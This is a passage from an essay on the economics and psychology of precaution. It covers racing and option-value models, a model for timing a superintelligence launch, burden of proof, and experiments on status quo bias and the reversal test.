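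Suppose, in the example, that a rival will certainly adopt the technology if the government waits. The rival would then take the whole gain, but any harm would fall on both. If the possible loss is 60, acting is worth 20 and waiting is worth −30. If it is 600, acting is worth −250 and waiting −300. Acting is better by 50 in both cases, so the size of the possible loss doesn't affect the choice.

This result applies only if holding back does not make the disaster less likely. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which is set before the race begins, when both sides can still choose to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. So a race weakens the case for one side to wait alone, but it also gives both sides a reason to seek an agreement to wait.

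### When uncertainty justifies more prevention now

Governments often have to decide how much of something to allow, not just whether to allow it. A pesticide, for example, may build up in the soil and later prove harmful. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked whether people should use less of such a product now if the science is unsettled but likely to improve. In their model, more scientific uncertainty means that future research could change people's beliefs by more, in either direction.

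The prospect of learning has two opposite effects. People who will know more in ten years can cut back then if the pesticide turns out to be harmful, which makes using it now less risky. But they may also learn that it is very harmful when a lot of it is already in the soil, which is a reason to use less now. Which effect is stronger depends on two features of people's attitude to risk. Let u be the function that measures how much people value each level of consumption, c:

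absolute risk aversion: A = −u″ / u′

prudence: P = −u‴ / u″

Absolute risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. Gollier and his co-authors found that greater uncertainty justifies more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

In a common family of functions, a single number, γ (gamma), describes a person's aversion to risk, with A equal to γ/c and P equal to (γ + 1)/c. The condition that P is greater than 2A then holds only when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5, P is 1.5/c and 2A is 1/c, so more uncertainty is a reason to use less of the pesticide now. If γ is 2, P is 3/c and 2A is 4/c, so it is a reason to use more. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel. Economists often assume a γ of 1 or more, in which case this model does not support the precautionary conclusion.

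People who dislike risk may still have good reason to limit the pesticide's use because of the harm they expect. The result concerns only how that limit should change when there is more for science to discover, and it assumes that science will make progress. If the uncertainty is likely to remain, the hope of learning later and the fear of learning too late are both weak reasons to change the limit.

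So without further assumptions, unsettled science doesn't justify either a risk critic's call to do more now or her opponents' call to do less.

### Knowledge that comes only from use

In the example, waiting teaches people something because somebody is doing research. But studying a technology without using it may reveal little. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based his case against precaution on this point in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer mainly by trial and error, since small mistakes teach people how to avoid large ones. He called the opposite policy "trial without error", because it forbids any trial until somebody can guarantee it will do no harm. A society that follows it avoids some accidents but also loses the knowledge and wealth that would have helped it cope with others.

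*Perils, Part 6* (2010), an attack on the precautionary principle, makes the same point with medical examples. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. According to the post, the US Food and Drug Administration's cautious response to a patient's death in a 1999 gene therapy trial set the field back by years. The post suggests that the agency could have required better-informed consent or added safeguards instead of halting all research.

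The philosopher Max More proposed replacing the precautionary principle with a "proactionary principle". It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count both the opportunities and the harms that a restriction would prevent, and keep any restriction in proportion to the danger. It is sound to count both, but Steel's version of the precautionary principle contains much the same idea of proportion. The main disagreement is about what should happen when the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

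Trial and error works only if someone survives the error and can correct it. A bad transfusion could kill a patient, but doctors could still learn from it and treat the next patient differently. If the first serious error with a technology destroys a society, nobody is left to apply the lesson. Wildavsky's argument therefore works best for the local, reversible harms that Taleb and colleagues would also leave to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

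Even when an error isn't final, people may discover it too late to correct it cheaply. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and other technologies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city can restrict cars more easily when it has a few hundred of them than after people have built homes reachable only by car.

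Collingridge's dilemma counts against both waiting and going ahead. Waiting doesn't help much if a technology's effects appear only with use, and going ahead may make the technology too expensive to control later. Collingridge advised favouring technologies where people can detect mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, and avoiding dependence on any one technology too early.

### Trials in stages

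Staged trials follow this advice. A developer might test a modified crop in a sealed greenhouse, then in an isolated field, then on a few farms, deciding at each stage whether to continue. Each stage exposes people to a little more danger but provides information that the previous one could not.

Suppose again that the technology brings a gain of 100 or a loss of 60, but that people learn nothing unless they use it. The government can try it at one hundredth of full scale for one period. If it is harmful, the government loses 0.6 and stops. If it is benign, the government gains 1 from the trial and then 89.1 by adopting the technology everywhere else. The plan has an expected value of 44.75, almost as much as if the government could learn the truth at no risk. The expected value is 15 for waiting without a trial and 20 for adopting at full scale immediately.

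The trial works so well because its harm is also one hundredth of the full harm. If the crop's genes could escape from the test field and spread everywhere, a harmful trial would cause the full harm of 60. The plan would then be worth about 15, no better than waiting and learning nothing. When harm can spread like this, the first release already risks all of it, so any useful stages have to come earlier, in the greenhouse or laboratory.

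Trials can also miss harms that appear only after many years or only at large scale. A year of testing could not have revealed a lung disease that takes decades to develop, and a few spray cans of chlorofluorocarbons would have had no measurable effect on the ozone layer. Regulators can keep monitoring the technology after approval and make developers pay for removing it, but neither measure helps if the damage is already permanent. Testing in stages also requires a willingness to stop. If investors have built the factories for full production, people may dispute a bad result at the third stage instead of halting.

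### A model that prices delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), who co-developed the reversal test, calculates how long people should wait to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. Such AI could either kill everyone or greatly extend their lives. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, because people who don't build it will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

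In the simplest version of the model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everybody at once. Only the lives of people who already exist count. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the probability of failure, launching gives people longer lives on average when

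(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. That cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

The choice changes when people can wait for safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year. Let P be the current risk, r the rate at which it is falling, m₀ the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. A little more waiting reduces the risk of failure at a yearly rate of rP. It costs m₀(1 − P) − m₁, because some people will die before a launch that would have saved them, minus a small credit for the life that people enjoy while they wait. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

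P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, people should launch once it has fallen to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should hold out for about 3%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting delays, some of which are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
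| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting usually adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the research is soon finished. Similarly, in the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only if it taught enough and the losses from delay were small enough.

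The results depend on how people value the future. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay is zero. If people care 3% less about each successive year, it becomes 29 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again. Bostrom describes the overall pattern as robust, but reasonable people disagree about the value judgements that determine the answer in cases like this one.

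In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% risk. Passing one test raises the probability that it has the lower risk from 50% to 83%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, passing raises that probability only to 53%. Such tests can identify a terrible system but do little to distinguish between two moderately dangerous ones.

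Tests let people launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, so there is no single best launch date. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk at launch. This is a good argument for deciding in stages instead of fixing the length of a pause in advance, provided that whoever controls the launch will delay it if the results are bad.

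Critics have mostly objected to the choice of values included in the model. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and may also want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Another critic, who writes as habryka, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it useful to work out what each part of a complex ethical view implies.

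The cut-offs are high mainly because the model excludes future people. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so the model treats a 50% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing half of humanity. Anyone who cares about future generations will think the first is much worse, since survivors of the second could rebuild. Bostrom had shown in 2003 that, if future people count, very long delays could be best when they make extinction less likely. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, reaches a similar view about molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people can have it for billions of years, so there is little reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forerunner of Bostrom's model, still found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that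 selfish people should accept more.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf. The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. Bostrom answered a related complaint by saying that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but it means a favourable calculation doesn't by itself entitle anybody to launch.

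Bostrom also says that no policy follows from the model alone, partly because a real pause may go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries, or a pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one. Computers might also improve so much during a pause that progress resumes at a dangerous speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a simpler test, in which a further month of delay is worthwhile if the protection it gives to later development exceeds the danger added while the laboratory learns. But the test assumes that the laboratory later resumes the same path, which would not hold if computing power had grown during the delay.

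Despite these limits, the model gives some support to risk critics as well as to their opponents. It leaves out future people and assumes enormous benefits for present ones, and both assumptions favour haste. Yet with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best choice in the model is to wait more than nine years. A critic who asks for a delay of that length, and can say what researchers would do with it, is not simply clinging to the status quo.

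### Who has to prove what

Many disputes about delay are about who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement places it on the proponents of an activity, while More's principle places it on those who want to restrict the activity. Placing the burden on proponents changes who pays for the research and what happens if it is inconclusive.

It is often reasonable for a company to pay for testing its own product, since it usually knows the product better than anyone else and expects to profit from it. But the company also has an interest in reassuring results, so outsiders should be able to check its work.

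We can work out the second change from the earlier example. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth half the time. With a possible loss of 60, waiting is worth 30 if regulators approve the technology when they learn nothing, and 22.5 if they reject it, so the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to block it. With a possible loss of 120, waiting is worth 15 if they approve in ignorance and still 22.5 if they reject, so the burden should fall on the proponents. Who should bear the burden depends on the stakes, and no general principle for or against new technologies can settle it.

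An earlier post in the same series, *Perils, Part 5*, complains that placing the burden on innovators makes them guilty until proven innocent. The comparison with a criminal trial is misleading. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is terrible, but a company that has to test a product before selling it is not being punished. The complaint has more force when opponents can make a company answer a question at great expense just by raising it. An evidence threshold limits this by requiring a feared harm to be credible before anyone has to answer it.

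Proof of complete safety can't be the standard, because no finite amount of testing could provide it. If a new drug causes a severe reaction in 1 in 1,000 people, there is still about a 5% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 will have one. If ten million people then took the drug, about 10,000 of them would have the reaction. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take a trial of about three million people, and it would still miss reactions that nobody thought to look for or that appeared after the trial ended.

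Existing products would fail such a standard too. If regulators apply it only to new ones, people may have to keep using something worse. Bleaching paper with chlorine produces toxic dioxin, and Tomasik imagines a new chemical that could replace chlorine but whose by-products nobody has studied. If regulators must assume that these are as poisonous as dioxin, they have no reason to prefer the new chemical, although it is probably safer. *Perils, Part 5* makes a similar complaint about crops. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in plants. According to the post, they have sold between one and two thousand of the resulting varieties with hardly any regulation, while regulators treat more precisely modified crops far more strictly.

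A better standard is for proponents to show that credible harms are unlikely enough, given how bad they would be and what people would otherwise use. A few studies might be sufficient for a new bleach. For an organism that could spread across a continent, regulators could reasonably ask for several independent lines of evidence before the first release. Regulators should also say in advance what results would satisfy them. Otherwise, proponents can never meet the standard, and a request for evidence becomes a permanent ban.

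## What experiments show about status quo bias

Status quo bias is one possible explanation when regulators demand more evidence about a new product than about the one it would replace. Psychologists and economists test for it by giving several groups the same options and changing only which option is the existing one. If people judge the options purely on their merits, that change should not affect their choices.

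### One choice with different starting points

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the students imagined inheriting a large sum and choosing among four investments. Some read only that they had inherited money. Others read that a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing in tax and fees. The percentages choosing each investment were:

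| Investment | When already held | When none was held | When another was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| High-risk company | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Every investment was most popular among the students who already held it. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 members, so no single row is strong evidence. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser made 66 such comparisons across six questions with two, three or four options. In 46 of them, the option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when another option was the status quo. If the wording had made no difference, about 11 would have had that order by chance.

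Two equations summarise the results. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then

share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × N

When two options are otherwise equally popular, the status quo therefore gets about 59% of the choices. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10% of people would otherwise choose rises to about 25%, while one that 90% would otherwise choose rises to about 92%.

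In another question, closer to real policy, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers, and read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The earlier decision influenced them, but they may have reasonably assumed that the previous commissioner knew something about the town's needs.

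That excuse does not apply to the question about offices. Students running an imaginary firm would pay about 10% of the rent of a newer, more convenient building to move into it. Students whose firm was already there wanted a saving of about 22% of the same rent to move out. In both versions, the new landlord paid the moving costs.

The students received no money for their answers, and people might choose more carefully when something is at stake. However, *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?* reports that Altmann and Falk found the bias in an experiment with real payments. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found it in university employees' actual choices of health insurance and pension investments.

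Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, after publishing their plans. The original study was worth repeating because, by their estimate, it had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. They found the bias again in questions about a road safety budget, investments and job offers, but little sign of it in a question about the colour of a car.

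The researchers used a statistic called Cohen's h to measure how much more popular an option was as the status quo than as an alternative to it. An h of 0.5 counts as a medium effect. In the second experiment, h ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 for investments and from 0.27 to 0.75 for jobs. If 25% of people choose an option when it is an alternative to the status quo, an h of 0.16 means that 32% choose it when it is the status quo, and an h of 0.75 means that 61% do.

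Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car question differed because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and she knows exactly what she will get. Someone who changes jobs may have to move house, and may dislike the new job for reasons the description didn't mention. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. If it is correct, some of what looks like bias in the other questions is a sensible response to difficulties and uncertainty that participants assumed a change would involve.

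### Keeping a power supply, a mug or a towel

*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991), a much-cited study of how households value a reliable electricity supply, found far larger differences among real consumers. The researchers asked about 1,500 customers, some with much more reliable service than others, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the other group's service.

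But nobody assigned these households to their service at random. People with a reliable supply may have bought equipment that depends on it, while people used to power cuts may own a generator. Each group could then have good reason to prefer what it had. This could explain part of the gap of more than 50 percentage points, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Exchange experiments remove this problem by assigning items at random. In the best-known one, students received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate and could then swap. About half should have received the gift they liked less, yet some 90% kept the one they had. Economists call this the endowment effect.

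The effect is weaker but still clear in the general population. In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) added an exchange to a representative survey of German households, using a registered analysis plan. Interviewers gave each household either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. In about 2,800 decisions, 32% of people swapped, compared with the roughly 50% expected if ownership made no difference. People who swapped were more likely to move house within Germany over the following year, which suggests that the small choice had something in common with larger ones.

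The exchange experiments are better evidence that people keep what they have than that they misjudge what is best, because people may grow fond of what they receive. The investment and budget questions come closer to testing judgement, because the options are hypothetical and people have had no time to grow fond of them.

### Competing explanations

Loss aversion is the usual explanation. On this account, a person who gives up a towel feels its loss more than she enjoys gaining a notebook. In the model that Fehr and Kübler use, she swaps only if

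value of notebook ≥ value of towel × (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η)

Here λ (lambda) is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain, and η (eta) is the weight she gives to feelings of gain and loss relative to the ordinary value of the objects. If η is 1 and λ is 2, she will keep the towel unless the notebook is worth at least one and a half times as much to her.

Experiments on wording confirm that people react differently to gains and losses. Bostrom and Ord describe one in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was described as the certain death of 400 people, only 22% chose it. The two wordings imply different baselines, and Sunstein's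 account of precaution also depends on which baseline people adopt.

The model also implies that more loss-averse people should swap less often. Fehr and Kübler tested this with two sets of questions about imaginary gambles and found no relationship. Other researchers have reported a relationship, mostly in smaller samples. People may also be averse to losing money in a gamble without being averse to giving up a towel. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the view that status quo bias is simply loss aversion.

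Some economists have defended the explanation by arguing that people measure losses against what they expect to have, not what they own. If so, people who know in advance that they can swap should be more willing to do it. In Germany, advance notice made almost no difference. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, varied only people's expectations of owning a mug or a pen, and found no evidence that expectations alone produce the endowment effect.

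A preference for doing nothing could also produce many of these results. In most of the experiments, the status quo is also what happens if nobody intervenes, so a person who keeps an investment may be attached to it or just reluctant to act. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron raised this problem in a 1992 paper on status quo and omission biases. Omission bias might, for example, lead a parent to refuse a vaccine because it could kill her child, even though the disease is more likely to do so.

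*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a preregistered meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, gives the best current estimate. People judged harm by action more harshly than harm by inaction, or avoided it more, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The plausible range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of blame, so people may condemn a harmful action much more strongly than they avoid taking it.

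Researchers can separate status quo bias from omission bias only when the present state will change unless somebody acts, as in Bostrom and Ord's example of poison entering the water supply. A person who prefers inaction will then let the change happen, while one who prefers the present state will try to stop it. Xiao and colleagues cite two papers from 1994 as some evidence that the biases operate independently. The difference matters for a technology that companies are already building, because status quo bias would lead a regulator to stop it and omission bias would lead her to leave it alone.

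People may prefer inaction because they want to avoid regret. According to Xiao and colleagues, people often regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting. Someone who expects this may keep an inferior option to avoid blame. To distinguish this motive from a simple dislike of acting, researchers would have to vary whether people will learn how the rejected option turned out, because they have less to regret if they never find out.

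Making a choice also takes effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out most of the trouble and expense of switching, and the German interviewers completed any swap on the spot, so these cannot explain much. But participants in both studies still had to compare the options. A person who keeps something good enough because further thought isn't worth the effort may be acting sensibly, at least when little is at stake.

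People may also treat age as a sign of quality. *Longer is Better?*, a University of Arkansas paper, describes five studies in which researchers varied how long something was said to have existed. In the first, participants compared two university degree requirements, one of which was randomly described as the existing rule. The longer that rule had supposedly been in force, the better they rated it. Participants also gave higher ratings to medical practices, paintings and trees that were described as older. Loss aversion probably doesn't explain the painting ratings, since people lose nothing by rating a painting they don't own.

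Favouring older things is a mistake in some cases but not in others. Age does not make a painting more beautiful, but doctors have had more chances to notice the dangers of a medical practice they have used for a century than of one they adopted last year.

### Judgements about new technologies

Researchers have often applied these findings to new technologies without testing whether they hold in those cases. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, for instance, calls it plausible that status quo bias partly explains opposition to drugs and devices that improve thinking, but its evidence for the bias comes from the general experiments.

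Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, tested the idea more directly. They told 401 American adults about aerogel, an extremely light material that few people know. Half read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and half that it was invented 15 years after, so a participant born in 1980 would read either 1965 or 1995. Both groups read that aerogel was now widely used, and rated its effect on society from −3 to 3. Those who thought it was older than they were rated it 0.25 standard deviations higher.

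Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, ran the same experiment with 396 Americans and found a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. The plausible range was −0.10 to 0.30, so this unpublished replication is consistent with both no effect and the original effect. Averaging the two estimates gives about 0.17, which is small. Ratings were favourable in both of Wu's groups, at 1.15 and 1.04, so the bias, if there is one, only made people slightly less enthusiastic about aerogel.

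Participants may also have reasonably inferred that the older material was safer, since they read nothing about aerogel's risks and the earlier date meant there had been 30 more years for problems to appear. But older participants read earlier dates than younger ones in the same group, and Wu found that they rated aerogel no more favourably, which counts against this explanation. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same safety record and the same number of years in use, and vary only whether the technology was already part of people's lives.

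In three further studies, part of a project with 2,454 participants in total, Smiley and Fisher asked about real technologies and found that people's age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their attitude to it. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, similarly found that when people judged what corrupts the young, they were more suspicious of technologies absent from their own childhoods. These results are correlations, and people who knew life before a technology may have noticed real losses that younger people cannot see. Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any of the technologies is harmful.

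Some experiments also suggest a bias in the opposite direction. In a simulated investment task with 147 participants and a game about sharing a limited resource with 143 participants, signs of high performance made people too optimistic about technology, especially unfamiliar technology. These samples are small, and the optimism was about whether the technology would succeed, not whether it would benefit society. A person could overestimate a new device's chances of working and still be too suspicious of its social effects.

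People also differ in how they weigh gains and losses. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* reports an exchange experiment with 607 people and a preregistered replication with 417. It treats some of them as "gain-loving", meaning that they give gains more weight than equal losses. If such people judged technologies the same way, they would lean towards change. So people could be biased towards the status quo on average while a minority have the opposite bias, and those who choose to develop or invest in new technologies may not be typical of the population.

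Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real decisions than in their questionnaire, because people have habits, past commitments and colleagues who resist change. But they found that the bias was weaker when people had strong preferences, as many participants in disputes about technology do. The questionnaire also gave students equally detailed information about every investment, whereas people nearly always know more about a technology they have used for decades than about one that doesn't exist yet.

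### From groups to individuals

The best of these experiments are convincing because they assign people to groups at random. If chance decides which version people read, the groups should have much the same tastes and knowledge, so a large difference in their choices must come from the wording. But researchers can see the bias only by comparing the groups, because a student who kept the inherited bonds might have chosen them anyway.

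Most people who chose the status quo in these experiments would probably have chosen the same option without the label. With two equally popular options, making one of them the status quo raises its share from 50% to 59%. Assuming that the label puts nobody off, only about 15% of the people who chose the status quo did so because of the label. With four equally popular options, the share rises from 25% to 38.5%, and about 35% of those who chose the status quo did so because of the label. Researchers can't tell who those people are. The results fit a group in which 17% always keep what they have and the rest ignore the label equally as well as one in which everyone leans slightly towards the status quo. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the results to the students, most accepted the overall pattern but doubted that they had shown the bias themselves.

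Giving one person both the neutral and the status quo version of a question doesn't easily solve the problem. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* explains that her answer to the neutral version can become the status quo for the next question, and that seeing the status quo version first can affect how she reads the neutral one. One group of researchers avoided this by using gambles. They first offered people the chance to swap a gamble with unknown odds for one with known odds, and later let them choose freely between two such gambles. Someone who kept the unknown odds the first time but chose the known odds the second time showed status quo bias.

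No such comparison exists for a person who argues against an unprecedented technology. Nobody can find out what she would have thought if she had grown up with it, and if she had, she would also have had decades of evidence about its effects. The experiments can detect bias because only the label favours the status quo, whereas a risk critic usually gives reasons that others can check.

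## The reversal test for status quo bias

Unlike the experiments, the reversal test can be used on a single person, who only has to answer one more question about the view she already holds. Bostrom and Ord illustrate the test with their example of a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good, and leave open whether some duty or right forbids enhancement.

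### The question in reverse

Opponents of enhancement fear that more intelligent people would get bored more easily, compete more fiercely, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. The test runs as follows:

1. A critic judges that changing some quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Someone asks her whether changing it in the opposite direction would have good consequences.
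3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why no change to the quantity could improve things.
4. If she can't, others have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Few people think that safely lowering everyone's intelligence would make the world better. A critic who also opposes raising intelligence therefore seems to believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

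Bostrom and Ord argue that humanity's current level of intelligence is unlikely to be a local optimum. If we plot how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, the line has hills and valleys, and only the hilltops are local optima. A random point on the line will nearly always be on a slope, where a change in one direction would improve the consequences. It would be a coincidence if humanity were on a hilltop, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that it is.

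This argument assumes that the present value arose by chance. A cook who has made the same soup for twenty years has tried more salt and less, so it is no coincidence that her usual amount is close to the best. The argument works better for quantities that nobody has adjusted for people's benefit.

A critic who accepts the opposite change also passes the test, without having to give an explanation. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they did not choose or design. He seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so Bostrom and Ord say that his view may pass. He could still be wrong, but he isn't defending the present amount of influence.

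In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It added that it would not favour shortening lives, and that it did not regard the present average lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject without explaining why it opposed both lengthening and shortening lives.

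### Evolution, transition costs and identity

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify keeping a quantity at its present value. They accept that each can succeed for some quantities but argue that all four fail for intelligence.

One explanation is that evolution has already found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too large or too small. But Bostrom and Ord give four reasons why it doesn't work for intelligence:

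- The environment has changed. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce and now makes them ill, while reading and arithmetic matter far more than they did on the savanna.
- Old trade-offs have weakened. A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans.
- Evolution may never have found a better design, especially if it required several mutations at once.
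- Natural selection favours traits that spread a person's genes, and these need not make anyone happier or kinder.

These replies remove a reason for thinking that the present level is best, but they don't show that a higher one would be better. They also apply to a defence of status quo bias itself. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that a preference for what is established probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be so, but the preference, like a taste for sugar, could have been more useful in the past than it is now.

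The second explanation is that the change would be too disruptive. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the trouble of switching might outweigh the benefit. Enhancement could likewise require new school curricula, and families might struggle if the children were much cleverer than their parents. Bostrom and Ord answer that people would go through these difficulties once and enjoy the benefits permanently, and that some families already cope with such differences. Their answer is weaker for problems that would not end, such as hostility between enhanced and unenhanced people, which could last as long as the benefits did.

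Transition costs sometimes justify keeping the status quo. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much. Bostrom and Ord agree that it might be better to leave height alone, so the test does not favour every change.

The third explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that people ought to benefit those who exist or will exist whatever anyone decides, but have no general duty to create other people with better lives. Having cleverer children in place of the children people would otherwise have might then be no moral improvement. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could look after them in old age and cure more diseases. Practically everyone also agrees that an adult would be foolish to eat lead paint and become less intelligent. If a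 small loss of intelligence would be bad for her, a small gain should be good for her, unless she happens to have exactly the right amount already.

A very large enhancement is harder to defend on this view because it might turn someone into a different person. Bostrom and Ord point out that growing up also changes people profoundly, and nobody thinks it is bad for children. But a child has few settled commitments to lose, while an adult may have a marriage, friendships and a life's work that matter to the person she is now.

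### The answer from risk

The fourth explanation is the closest to the argument for precaution. A critic may admit that the present level of intelligence is probably not the best and still oppose changing it, because a mistake could do much more harm than success would do good.

Bostrom and Ord accept that, for some quantities, uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo. But they say this holds only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains, and surprises can be good as well as bad. They imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The group could not have foreseen literature, music or modern medicine. Bostrom and Ord think that people today may be equally unable to imagine what they are missing, so the uncertainty is a strong point in favour of cognitive enhancement.

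Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, doubts that the group would have gained so much. They would probably have lived longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier. The example also leaves out harms that may still come. Higher intelligence made it possible to build nuclear weapons, and if a nuclear war ever destroyed humanity, the enhancement would seem to have done more harm than good. Since nobody knows the eventual outcome, the example shows that great benefits can be hard to foresee, but not that they are likely to outweigh the harms.

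When one possible loss is extinction, the rule about expected gains and losses still applies, but the answer depends heavily on a probability that may be unknown. Suppose a change would bring a gain of 100 unless it caused a permanent catastrophe, a loss of 5,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the change has an expected value of 49, but at 10% it is −410. Unexpected benefits could make the expected value positive again, but only if they were large and likely enough to offset the risk of losing 5,000.

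A critic can also appeal to option value when the loss is permanent. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, Bostrom and Ord's rule favours the change. But if waiting would show whether the change is safe and reduce the gain only to 90, waiting is worth 0.99 × 90, or 89.1, compared with 49 for changing at once. If people could instead reverse the damage after losing only 500, changing at once would be worth 94, and they should not wait. So when a loss cannot be undone, a critic can defend keeping the parameter at its present value for now without believing that it is a local optimum, if she can say what people would learn in the meantime.

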